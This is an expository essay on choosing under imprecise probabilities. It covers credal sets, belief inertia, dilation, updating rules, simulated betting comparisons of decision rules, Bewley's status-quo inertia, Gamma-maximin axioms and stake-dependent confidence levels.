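Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on the scale. Option 3 beats option 5 over 83% of the interval from 0.28 to 0.70 if equal steps in probability get equal weight, but over 92% if equal steps in the odds of heads to tails do. Option 3 wins over most of the interval on both scales, but if the flip point were nearer the middle, which option wins over most of it could depend on the scale.

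The reply works only for people who have no view about which distributions are more plausible. Anyone with even a rough view loses information by stating only the set. Some methods for choosing without a recommendation try to use that information.

### Paralysis

The philosopher Jon Williamson (2010) argues that this lack of guidance counts against credal sets themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, a person whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1 cannot compare a bet on heads with a bet on tails, and this inability shows that something is wrong with the theory of belief.

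Häggström's highly critical review, *How objective is objective Bayesianism*, lists three requirements of Williamson's alternative. Degrees of belief should be probabilities, fit the evidence, and otherwise be spread as equally as possible over the basic outcomes. For the coin, the most equal distribution in the range from 0.28 to 0.70 is 0.5. Option 3 is best at that probability, so the rule can recommend it.

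However, the method also recommends option 3 if the interval is 0.45 to 0.60, or if there is no evidence. Option 3 is certain to have the highest expected utility in the first case, but could fall short of the best option by as much as 2 units in the second. Someone who reports only "0.5, so option 3" leaves out this difference, which could matter to whoever bears the loss.

The method also needs a list of basic outcomes. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Ignoring what has already come out, the method gives a probability of 1/2 that the next object is toothpaste if the basic outcomes are "toothpaste" and "anything else", and 1/3 if jellyfish is listed separately. Williamson knows that the answer depends on the language used to describe the problem, and argues that the choice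 of language reflects some of the evidence. This argument is plausible for a coin but hard to believe for the bag.

Defenders of credal sets deny that a theory of belief should always produce a ranking. Mark Kaplan argues that complete preferences are the wrong ideal, even for someone who could achieve them, because a person who had them on poor evidence would be "not giving evidence its due". Elga (2010) quotes Walley as holding that beliefs should be indeterminate where there is little evidence, though the paper, *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, defends the opposite view. On Kaplan and Walley's account, leaving options unranked can correctly reflect what the evidence supports.

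With a single probability, at least one side of a bet is always acceptable, whatever the odds, because if one side has an expected value of e, the other has an expected value of −e. A person with a credal set can turn down both sides of a bet on the stranger's bag, as many people would want to.

Being forced to choose does not give someone the missing ranking either. Joyce points out that we need to know more about a person's state of mind to tell whether their choice reveals what they want. For example, someone who picks option 3 because it comes first on a form has not formed a belief about the coin by doing so.

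These replies defend the credal set as a description of the evidence. They do not show that the description is enough to act on, and Williamson could fairly say that beliefs are supposed to guide action. But "paralysis" is too strong a word for the position of an individual using maximality, who may choose any option the rule keeps. The word fits better for an organisation that must show that a change is better before making it, because without a recommendation it keeps the default.

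## How evidence narrows a set, leaves it unchanged or widens it

An organisation without a recommendation can sometimes collect more evidence before it uses the default. Someone with a single probability distribution learns by conditioning, which means replacing the probability of each hypothesis with its probability given the evidence. The usual rule for a credal set is to drop any distribution that gave the evidence a probability of zero and condition each of the others.

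Suppose that some evidence is ten times as likely if hypothesis H is true as it is if H's only rival is true. Under each distribution,

odds of H after the evidence = 10 × odds of H before it.

For example, a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The evidence turns these into odds of 10 to 9, which is a probability of about 0.53. The same calculation at both ends of four different ranges gives:

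| Probability of H before | Probability of H after |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.01 to 0.9999 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.53 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For someone who started with 0.1 to 0.9, the evidence settles whether to bet on H at even odds, because H is now more likely than not under every distribution. The range that started at 0.001 to 0.999 is still almost as wide as before, but after six independent pieces of evidence this strong, its lower end will have risen to about 0.999.

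The range, initially 0.01 to 0.1, has widened. The evidence multiplies all the odds by the same number, so the ratio between the highest and lowest odds stays the same. The range of probabilities narrows only when the evidence pushes it close to 0 or 1, and evidence for an unlikely hypothesis at first pushes it towards the middle, which widens it.

### Belief inertia

The range from 0 to 1 does not change, however strong the evidence is, because a prior of 0 stays at 0 and a prior of 1 stays at 1. Leaving out the two endpoints doesn't help, because the set still contains priors low enough to keep H improbable after any given amount of evidence. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*, and Levi discussed it in 1980.

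According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley was not troubled by it. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that nobody should expect to be useful in practice. He proposed starting with a range slightly narrower than the full range from 0 to 1, such as 0.001 to 0.999. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief.

Both responses assume that a person may exclude extreme probabilities before there is any evidence against them. Excluding more of them also makes the person learn faster. If the lowest prior is 0.001, three pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten raise it to about one half, but if it is one in a million, it takes six. Peden (2024), in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, argues that this is a problem for anyone who thinks that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. They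 seem to have to either give almost all evidence too little weight or abandon that view. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make beliefs depend on whether a person became aware of new possibilities before or after getting the evidence.

A wide range does not always cause inertia, which can also occur with a narrower one. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that a set can be stuck between 0.1 and 0.9 if the distributions at its limits do not respond to evidence. This would happen if one distribution gave probability 1 to a coin's chance of heads being 0.1 and another gave probability 1 to its being 0.9, because no number of tosses would change either distribution.

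In contrast, Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* starts with a range from 0 to 1 for the next toss and still allows learning. Each distribution in the model gives its initial opinion the weight of a fixed number of tosses, s. After h heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads lies between

h / (n + s) and (h + s) / (n + s).

With s = 2, 60 heads in 100 tosses give a range from 0.588 to 0.608. The range can narrow because the model restricts some probabilities even before any tosses. For example, it limits the initial probability of heads followed by tails to at most 1/6, whereas the probability for a coin known to be fair is 1/4.

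### Imperfect observation

Statisticians call a set like this *near-ignorant*, because it has the widest possible range for some questions but not for all. People who start from such a set can learn about the coin only if they can see for certain how each toss lands. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) analyses the case where they cannot.

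Suppose a doctor tests a sample of people for a disease, starting with a range from 0 to 1 for the probability that the next person has it. With a perfect test, the doctor learns just as in the coin example. But if the test gives both false positives and false negatives, however rarely, the range is still 0 to 1 after any number of results.

This happens because a near-ignorant set contains distributions that put almost all their probability on practically nobody being ill. A single positive result from a perfect test would be impossible if nobody were ill, so even these distributions have to change. A positive result from an imperfect test could be an error. If nobody were ill and 1% of healthy people test positive, the probability of 100 positive results in a row would be 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is tiny but not zero. Some distributions in the set put so much probability on practically nobody being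 ill that, under them, all 100 results are still probably errors.

Piatti and colleagues prove this for any near-ignorant set and any continuous function f of the unknown chances. If the prior range for the expectation of f runs from the lowest to the highest value f can take, and the probability of the data is positive whatever the true chances are and varies continuously with them, then the data leave the range unchanged. Measurements with normally distributed errors also meet the condition on the data, since any reading is possible whatever the true value.

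In Walley's model, the lower probability of illness rises above 0 if and only if a test gives a result that no healthy person could produce, and the upper probability falls below 1 if and only if a test gives a result that no ill person could produce. Similarly, a record of failure-free test miles would not narrow the range of probabilities if it could have missed a failure.

Analysts who use a single prior often ignore very small error rates, because including them would hardly change the answer. With a near-ignorant set, this shortcut can hide that the data support no conclusion. Piatti and colleagues conclude that near-ignorance is not a realistic starting point, and recommend work on weak priors that assume slightly more. In the medical example, the doctor would have to rule out in advance the distributions that make it almost certain that nobody is ill. This assumption seems reasonable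 for most diseases, but the test results cannot justify it.

### Discarding distributions that predicted badly

Another remedy is to change the updating rule. In *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, Cattaneo objects that the usual rules are discontinuous, which makes their results fragile. The medical test looks like an example, since learning stops as soon as the error rates rise above zero. The alternative, the *α-cut*, has two steps. A person first drops every distribution that made the evidence less than α times as probable as the distribution that made it most probable, as in the triage and driving simulations. The person then conditions the remaining distributions as usual.

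Suppose the prior probability of H ranges from 0 to 1, and the evidence is ten times as likely if H is true as if it is false. A distribution that gives H a prior probability of p then gives the evidence (1 + 9p)/10 times the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. With α = 0.75, the rule drops every p below about 0.72, and conditioning turns the remaining range into 0.96 to 1. With α = 0.2, the range after conditioning is 0.56 to 1. With α at 0.1 or below, the rule drops nothing and the inertia returns, so the range stays at 0 to 1.

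The choice of α therefore makes a large difference, and the evidence does not determine it. The rule also assumes that a distribution which predicted the evidence badly is unreliable and should have no further influence. This can produce too much confidence. Someone who began with a probability of exactly one half for H would now give it 0.91, while someone who began in complete ignorance and used α = 0.75 would give it at least 0.96. Kim (2016), in *A dilemma for the imprecise bayesian*, similarly objects that another alternative to the usual rule can lead to very precise beliefs on weak evidence.

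Bradley (2022), in *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong*, defends a rule of this kind and accepts that it satisfies only a weaker form of coherence. Peden and colleagues show how serious this can be with an example in which they apply the cut separately to heads and to tails, starting from a wide set and with α = 0.75. After eight heads in nine tosses, the lower probability is 0.74 for heads and 0.69 for tails. Someone willing to buy bets at those prices would pay about 1.42 for two bets, one on heads and one on tails, that together pay exactly 1.

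This version of the rule can also stop narrowing the range as evidence accumulates. Starting from complete ignorance, the range for heads is 0.75 to 1 after one head and still 0.75 to 1 after 200 heads in a row. This seems to happen because the rule applies its cutoff to single tosses. If it compared probabilities for the whole record, 200 heads would rule out every distribution with a fixed chance of heads below 0.9986.

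### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a range whichever way it turns out, which is called *dilation*. The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the statement is true writes it on one side of the coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. They paint over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then toss it. The coin lands with the statement face up.

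Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. The coin has now landed with the statement face up. If the statement is true, it is on the heads side, so the coin landed heads, and if it is false, the coin landed tails. The probability of heads is now the same as the probability that the statement is true, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the negation had landed face up, the probability of heads would be one minus the probability of the statement, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

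White finds this absurd. What you saw seems irrelevant to how the coin landed, since you have no idea whether the statement is true. You also knew in advance that your range would be 0 to 1 whatever you saw. Under the reflection principle, your present beliefs should match what you expect to believe later, so it seems you should have had that range from the start.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replies that the evidence is relevant under every distribution except those that give the statement a probability of exactly 1/2. For a committee member who gives the statement 0.9, the probability of heads becomes 0.9 if the statement is face up and 0.1 if the negation is. The average is 1/2, so this member satisfies reflection, as do all the others. The two possible results produce different sets of distributions with the same range for heads. The original set was also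 imprecise about some events, since it gave "heads, with the statement face up" any probability from 0 to 1/2.

The reply convincingly answers the charge of irrationality. If several people with definite but different opinions about the statement saw the coin, they would then disagree about heads, and none of them would have made a mistake. But the reply does not help someone who has to act, because a bet on heads at good odds was clearly worth taking before the coin landed and no longer clearly is.

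Changing the updating rule does not clearly solve the problem. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare the usual rule with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. They show that the same evidence can widen a range under one alternative and narrow it under the other. Neither the usual rule nor the geometric rule allows learning without prior information.

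### Paying to avoid evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has a negative expected value for someone who maximises expected utility under a single distribution. The evidence lets them choose the best option for each possible result, instead of the one option that is best on average over all the results, so their expected utility is at least as high as it would be without the evidence.

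*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns of ten marbles each. Urn X has eight black marbles and two white, and urn Y has two black and eight white. A fair coin decides which urn someone will draw from, and you may take a bet that wins 3 units on black and loses 1 on white. If you don't know which urn it is, the bet is worth 1. If you find out first, you will take the bet for urn X, where it is worth 2.2, and decline it for urn Y, where it is worth −0.2. Finding out therefore raises your expectation from 1 to 1.1.

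Now suppose you know only that the two urns together hold ten black and ten white marbles. The probability of black is still 1/2, so the bet is worth 1. But once you know which urn it is, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet is worth between −1 and 3. A person who follows Γ-maximin would then decline the bet whichever urn it was, and get 0. This person would therefore pay any fee below 1 unit to avoid being told which urn it is.

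The committee analogy shows where the theorem fails. One member thinks that all the black marbles are in X, and another thinks that they are all in Y. Each would welcome the information if they could then decide alone. But both know that the committee, once it has the information, will decline the bet whatever the information shows, so they agree to pay not to receive it.

Maximality does not require anyone to pay to avoid learning which urn it is. After finding out, a person may either bet or decline. For the member who thinks that all the black marbles are in X, finding out is worth 1.5 if the committee then bets only on X, and −0.5 if it bets only on Y. Paying not to know is worth slightly less than 1, so neither choice is certain to be better. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality can permit paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it. This result is plausible because maximality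 always allows the choice that each member would make after seeing the evidence.

They count this in favour of maximality, and cite earlier work showing that no other rule for credal sets does better. The result is still uncomfortable, because anyone who finds it irrational to pay to remain ignorant will want a rule that forbids it.

### The ambiguity dilemma

These examples show that credal sets can make learning slow or unwelcome, but not how much this harms decisions in an ordinary problem. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, measured the harm in simulated betting games. They concluded that people face a choice between representing their ignorance well and making good decisions, and called this the *ambiguity dilemma*. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated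 decisions*, repeated the exercise with seven decision rules.

In each game, a simulated player sees four tosses of a coin and may bet on the fifth or abstain. A ticket that pays 1 on heads costs δ, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails costs 1 − δ, where δ is a random number between 0 and 1. A test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and players remember every toss. There are 1,000 tests for each of five coins, whose chances of heads are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

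The benchmark is a Bayesian with a flat prior, for whom the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

The other players have a credal set that gives the range

(h + 1) / (n + 100) to (h + 99) / (n + 100).

After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the Bayesian's probability is 0.93 and the range for the others is 0.2 to 0.984. If a ticket on heads costs 0.55, they choose as follows:

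| Player | Choice |
|---|---|
| Flat-prior Bayesian | bet on heads |
| Optimist (Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 1/4 on the worst case) | bet on heads |
| Pessimist (Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 3/4 on the worst case) | abstain |
| Γ-maximin | abstain |
| Minimax regret | abstain |
| Opportunity risk optimisation (more weight on the worst case when the range is wide) | abstain |
| Interval dominance, with a random choice among the survivors | heads, tails or abstain, at random |
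| MaxEnt (uses the probability in the range nearest to 1/2) | bet on tails |

The Bayesian earned the most overall. Some of the other players matched it when the coin was close to fair, but none did better with any coin. Among the players with credal sets, the optimist did best and those using Γ-maximin and interval dominance did worst. With a 0.9 chance of heads, the Bayesian bet on heads in about 899 of the 1,000 games, almost exactly as often as someone who knew the coin's bias would. The optimist did so in 869 games and the Γ-maximin player in 830, abstaining in another 77.

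Caution did not reduce the chance of an overall loss either. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis) reports that the Bayesian was also the least likely to be losing money overall, because early winnings covered later losses. In the follow-up, minimax regret and the pessimist came close to the Bayesian on this measure. Interval dominance did by far the worst, partly because it chose at random among the options it had not ruled out, which often led to bets on the wrong side.

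The size of the gap depends on when one looks. For a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads and evenly spread prices, the design implies these expected payoffs per game:

| Player | Game 1 | Game 21 | Average over 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-prior Bayesian | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.410 |
| Optimist | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.407 |
| Γ-maximin | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.402 |

Γ-maximin loses nearly all the possible gain in the first game, but only about 2% over the whole test. With enough tosses, all the players converge on the same behaviour, which is why the researchers concentrated on the short run. They argue that even small differences can matter in a competition. The early losses would matter more to someone with only a few decisions to make.

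The results also depend on which credal set is used. The optimist bets on heads whenever the ticket costs less than the midpoint of the range, which is (h + 50)/(n + 100). A flat-prior Bayesian who had already seen 49 heads and 49 tails would do the same. With Walley's model and s = 2, the midpoint would be (h + 1)/(n + 2), so the optimist would make the same bets as the flat-prior Bayesian, despite starting with a range from 0 to 1. In this game, then, a wide initial range need not lead to worse bets if the set narrows quickly. Radzvilas and colleagues could reply that such a set soon stops representing ignorance, since the width of its range falls to 1/3 after four tosses.

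Players who learned by Dempster's rule did about as well as those who conditioned every distribution. Peden and colleagues found the same for players who learned by the α-cut with α = 0.75, again with the optimist's decision rule.

The game suits a flat prior, because the coin's chance of heads never changes and every player knows that the tosses are independent. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a badly biased prior could do worse than the players with credal sets. They also leave open what would happen if the chance of heads drifted, or if the players did not know which outcomes were possible.

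## Ways to choose when the rule gives no recommendation

Evidence may arrive too late or leave the credal set too wide, and someone still has to choose. For Troffaes's coin, whose probability of heads p lies between 0.28 and 0.70, maximality keeps four options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | above 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | below 0.4 |
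| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | between 0.4 and 2/3 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | never |

The set does not rank these options, so every way of choosing among them adds something that the evidence did not supply.

### Keeping the status quo

Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which a person keeps the status quo unless some alternative is better under every distribution. Suppose all six original options are available. A person who holds option 1, 2, 3 or 5 keeps it. A person who holds option 4 switches to option 5, and one who holds option 6 switches to option 1, because these are the only switches that are improvements throughout the interval. Inertia always produces a choice here, but the choice depends on where the person starts, and only a person who starts with option 3 ends up with it.

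Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and accepts that a person who switched to an unranked alternative would be equally rational.

The status quo is also hard to define, and Bewley gives three answers. If an option turns up that the person had thought impossible, the status quo is the plan they were already following. If the person expected new options, the status quo is to leave each of them unused. Bewley proves that if the new options are independent of everything else that matters to the person, a plan with this kind of inertia can be one that no other plan beats under every distribution. The third answer, the loosest, is for people who make only rough plans and keep to them until a change is clearly an improvement.

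Bewley's example shows the weakness of the loose version. A person expects a future income of 3 or 5 and puts the probability of the lower figure between 1/6 and 1/3. Without insurance, borrowing 2 units to spend now is a reasonable plan. An insurer then offers 2 extra units if income is low, in exchange for 1 unit if it is high. With the example's utility function, buying a little of this insurance is worthwhile only if the probability of a low income is above 1/5, so under the inertia rule the person declines. But the person could have foreseen the offer, borrowed slightly more, and planned to buy the insurance if it came. That plan is better under every distribution, however unlikely the offer was. Bewley concludes that ignoring a foreseeable option is not rational, and defends the loose version on the more modest ground that nobody can plan for everything.

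People show inertia in experiments, though not only for Bewley's reason. In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?* (2016 working paper, journal article 2017), Sautua had participants choose between two simple gambles, one of which was the status quo. Inertia was large, and Sautua attributes it equally to indecision under ambiguity and to fear of regretting a switch.

Sautua's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification* (2016) shows how to separate the two causes with a companion experiment. One group of 51 participants picked five numbers and one of two ten-sided dice, and would win $10 if their die landed on one of their numbers. They could then switch to the other die and receive an extra 10 cents. Another group of 49 picked a colour and one of two bags, each holding ten red and blue balls in an unknown mix, and could switch bags for the same bonus. Bewley's theory predicts that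 people will switch dice, since both dice win with probability 1/2 and switching adds a bonus, but will keep their bag, because the other bag might contain fewer balls of their colour. Fear of regret would stop people switching in either case. Many participants kept their die, and more kept their bag.

The difference between the groups fits Bewley's theory, with two reservations. First, an assistant had set the contents of each bag by drawing a number from 0 to 10 in front of the participants. They could work out from this that each bag gave a chance of exactly 1/2, so the bonus should have decided their choice. Second, participants could also split their stake and play both gambles for $5 each. More people did so with the bags than with the dice, and the difference came from people who had refused to switch bags. Bewley's theory predicts that they would have kept the original gamble again.

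Other experiments fit the theory less well. Maltz and Romagnoli (2016), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, found a bias towards the status quo only when one option was ambiguous and the other was not. Under Bewley's theory, inertia should also appear when both are ambiguous. In three experiments, Roca, Hogarth and Maule (2006), in *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias*, found that people who already held an ambiguous option preferred to keep it rather than exchange it for an unambiguous one. Inertia therefore differs from caution because it protects whatever is already in place, including a product of unknown safety.

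Accepting a default is sometimes reasonable. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, consider an employee who knows little about pensions and has to fill in a form. If the administrators set the default to whatever most employees would choose, the default carries information and the employee may do well to accept it. They add that this can lead to herd behaviour. The argument does not apply where the default is an accident of history or was set by people with interests of their own. The choice of default also determines who has to produce evidence, which is why it matters so much in law, including the law on AI.

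### Choosing cautiously

A person with no status quo can complete the ranking by favouring certainty. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) proves that this leads to Γ-maximin.

They give a person two rankings. One contains only the preferences that the person could convince others are right, and it follows the unanimity rule, with "at least as good" in place of "better". The other describes what the person will actually do. It has to rank every pair, and others need only be unable to convince the person that it is wrong. Two axioms connect the rankings:

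- *Consistency.* If f is at least as good as g in the justifiable ranking, it is also at least as good in the final one.
- *Default to certainty.* If an uncertain option is not at least as good as a certain payoff in the justifiable ranking, the final ranking prefers the certain payoff.

A lottery with known probabilities counts as certain here. The final ranking must also be transitive and continuous.

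Option 3 on the coin shows how the proof works. Its expected utility is 2 + p, which is lowest at p = 0.28, where it equals 2.28. Compare it with a certain payoff c:

1. If c is 2.28 or less, option 3 is at least as good under every distribution. By consistency, the person ranks option 3 at least as high as c.
2. If c is above 2.28, option 3 is worse under at least one distribution. By default to certainty, the person prefers c.
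3. The preference therefore changes at exactly 2.28, and by continuity option 3 is exactly as good as 2.28 for certain.

By the same argument, every option is exactly as good as its lower expectation. It follows by transitivity that the person ranks options by their lower expectations, and so picks option 5 from the menu.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker axiom, *caution*, which requires only that the certain payoff be at least as good in such cases. This version adds the requirement that the final ranking satisfy the limited form of independence that Gilboa and Schmeidler had used. In both versions, uncertainty aversion follows from the axioms, whereas in the earlier theorem it was itself an axiom.

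The result explains how someone could hold both Bewley's view of the evidence and Gilboa and Schmeidler's view of choice. It does not show that evidence favours caution, because the second axiom assumes a cautious attitude without justifying it. If we reversed that axiom, so that a person took the uncertain option unless the certain payoff was at least as good under every distribution, the same steps would make every option as good as its upper expectation. The person would then follow Γ-maximax and pick option 2.

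Gilboa and colleagues accept that caution is much more demanding than consistency, and that many people find its results too extreme. As an alternative, they discuss dropping caution and applying Γ-maximin to a subset of the original set. With an interval from 0.36 to 0.70, for example, the rule picks option 3 instead of option 5. If the final ranking must satisfy full independence, the subset shrinks to a single distribution, and the axioms do not determine which one. They also point out that even the original set involves judgement, because what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics.

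*From Preferences to Choice* (Girlanda, 2014) extends the theorem to a person considering several ways of completing the ranking. The final choice then depends on the person's attitude towards these completions, so a question about how to complete a ranking arises again, this time about how to rank the completions themselves.

### Using caution only as a second test

Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, did not think all E-admissible options were equally good. His rule applies a further test of security, which keeps the E-admissible options with the best worst case. In the coin example, options 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible, and the rule picks option 3 because it has the highest lower expectation of the three. Option 5, which Γ-maximin picks, is excluded because it is not E-admissible.

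We could also measure an option's security by its lowest payoff instead of its lower expectation. We would choose option 3 on either measure. If only options 1 and 2 were available, the lower expectation would favour option 2, but the lowest payoff would not decide between them because it is zero for both.

The rule's choice also depends on which options are available. Without option 2, option 5 is best for any p below 0.35, so it becomes E-admissible. The rule then chooses option 5 because its security level is 2.35, against 2.28 for option 3. Adding option 2 changes the choice to option 3, although the rule does not choose option 2 itself. Minimax regret has the same weakness, but adding option 2 changes its choice from option 3 to option 5.

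Levi's rule can also produce the extreme results of Γ-maximin. In the example of the warehouse with an unknown probability of flooding, both storage methods are E-admissible, so the rule applies the security test. It therefore selects method B, as Γ-maximin does, although B is better only in a flood and only by 0.1. Anyone who rejected Γ-maximin because of this example has the same reason to reject Levi's rule.

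### Fitting the set to the stakes

The methods described so far treat every distribution in the set alike. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that a person should also consider how reliable each distribution is. In one of their examples, someone who knows two tennis players well may judge them evenly matched, while someone who has never heard of either may also see no reason to favour one. A single probability of 1/2 for each player would describe both situations, even though only the first person has good evidence for it.

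In their theory, a person chooses a minimum level of reliability, drops the distributions that fall below it, and applies Γ-maximin to the rest. Brian Hill has developed a related approach in which a person has several credal sets, one inside another. A larger set rules out less, so the person can be more confident that it is wide enough. The stakes then determine which set to use. Suppose that someone has three sets for the coin:

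| Stakes | Probability of heads | Unanimity recommends | Γ-maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.45 to 0.60 | option 3 | option 3 |
| Medium | 0.41 to 0.66 | option 3 | option 3 |
| High | 0.28 to 0.70 | nothing | option 5 |

Someone could therefore take option 3 when each unit is worth a cent but hesitate when it is worth a thousand dollars. Under ordinary expected utility, multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number never changes the choice.

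This matches how many careful people behave: they act on a reasonable guess when little is at stake and want firmer grounds when the stakes are high. They also have less to specify than with a full set of weights, because they only need to say which sets they are more confident in, without assigning a number to every distribution.

Some scientific assessments already give both a range of probabilities and a level of confidence in that range. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) to eventually warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5°C. It judged warming of more than 6°C "very unlikely" (a probability of at most 10%), but with only medium confidence.

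The philosophers Richard Bradley and Casey Helgeson, with Hill, have used the approach to explain how such statements could guide decisions. A planner can rely on the 10% figure if a decision needs only medium confidence, but can use only the first statement if it needs high confidence. The first statement allows a probability of up to 34% that warming falls outside the range, and all of that probability could lie above 6°C. A sea wall that looks adequate under the 10% figure may therefore look far too low under the first statement.

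Under this approach, someone has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Scientists can supply the nested sets, but this decision expresses an attitude to risk and belongs to whoever is responsible for the final choice. The approach can also be abused. If a company has to show more confidence for a large release than for a small one, it could divide the large release into a hundred small ones that each pass the easier test, even though all of them would fail together if the product had a hidden fault. The stakes therefore have to cover everything that could go wrong for the same reason, and that boundary may be hard to draw.

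### Measuring the support for each option

Another method measures how much of the credal set makes each option optimal. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes two such measures, both based on the set of distributions under which an E-admissible option has the highest expected utility. The *maximal extent* is the greatest distance between any two distributions in this set. The *uniform extent* is half the width of the largest regular region that fits inside it. With three or more states, the two measures can rank options differently, because a long, thin set has a large maximal extent and a small uniform extent.

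In their example, one bet pays 1 if an outcome occurs, another pays 1 if it does not, and the probability of the outcome lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The first bet is best when that probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, which gives it a maximal extent of 0.3 and a uniform extent of 0.15. The second is best between 0.3 and 0.5, with extents of 0.2 and 0.1. The first bet therefore ranks higher on both measures. If each probability is the opinion of a committee member, the members who support the first bet differ more widely in their opinions than those who support the second.

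For Troffaes's coin, the maximal extent is simply the width of the part of the interval where an option is best. It is 0.27 for option 3, 0.12 for option 2 and 0.03 for option 1. Expressed as shares of the interval, with a second column for the odds of heads to tails, the results are:

| Option | Share in probabilities | Share in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 63% | 69% |

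Option 3 has the most support on both scales, but options 1 and 2 swap ranks, so the measure depends on the scale, as equal weights do.

This leads to the more basic objection that measuring the set brings back the single distribution that the set was meant to replace. With one coin and two options, the difference between the options' expected utilities is a straight line in p, so the option that is better over more than half the interval is also better at the midpoint, here 0.49. Someone who used the method would therefore choose exactly as if the probability of heads were 0.49. With more options or more states, the match is no longer exact, but the method still relies on a judgement about how much each part of the set counts.

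Jansen and colleagues also measure how close an option that is not E-admissible comes to being so. A maximal option must match each rival under some distribution, and the measure is how far apart those distributions are. Maximality and E-admissibility are therefore the two ends of a scale. For option 5 on the coin, the gap runs from 0.35, the highest p at which it matches option 3, to 0.4125, the lowest p at which it matches option 2. If the gap is small, committee members with similar opinions could together defend the option against all its rivals, even though no single member would choose it.

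The measure can break ties that Γ-maximin leaves. Jansen and colleagues add two options to the pair of bets. One pays 0.4 for certain, and the other pays 0.6 on the first outcome and about 0.31 on the second. Both have a lower expectation of 0.4, so Γ-maximin cannot separate them, and neither is E-admissible. The gap is 0.3 for the certain payment but only about 0.09 for the other option, which is some reason to prefer the option with the smaller gap.

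### Waiting, drawing lots and setting consequences aside

Someone who cannot rank the options may prefer to wait for more evidence. But waiting usually has a disadvantage too, and the unanimity rule may not rank it against choosing now. Suppose a test would reveal the coin's exact bias for a fee. Under any distribution that makes one value of p certain, the test is worth as much as the best option at that p, less the fee. This value is lowest at p = 0.4, where it is 2.4 less the fee, so taking the test is better than option 5 if the fee is below 0.05. Compared with option 3, the test gains 0.6 less the fee if p is 0.28, and loses the fee if p is 0.5. The unanimity rule therefore gives no recommendation between the test and option 3, however small the fee. The same is true when the test is compared with option 1 or option 2.

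Waiting also requires a decision about what happens in the meantime. An engineer who postpones deciding whether to close a damaged bridge must still keep it open or closed until the decision is made. Deferral therefore depends on a default, as Bewley's inertia does.

Drawing lots looks like a neutral way to choose among options that are all permissible, but it can make things worse. If someone picks option 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the expected utility is

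[4p + (4 − 4p) + (2 + p)] / 3 = 2 + p/3,

which is below option 3's 2 + p for every p in the interval. The fair draw is worse than option 3 under every distribution, even though each option in the draw is E-admissible. Jansen and colleagues prove that a mixture is E-admissible only if all the options in it are best under the same distribution. Here that allows mixtures of options 2 and 3, which tie at p = 0.4, and of options 3 and 1, which tie at p = 2/3.

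Drawing lots can still be useful as a hedge. The mixture of options 2 and 3 that beats option 5 has the same expected payoff whichever way the coin lands, but only before the draw. Afterwards the person has one of the two options, whose value again depends on p, and may want to draw again. The hedge therefore works for someone who evaluates the draw and the coin together and accepts the result.

People differ in whether they take this wider view. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, studied experiments in which participants make several decisions and one decision, selected at random, counts. The random selection is itself a kind of lottery and can hedge against ambiguity. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their decisions as one combined problem, and the rest took each one separately.

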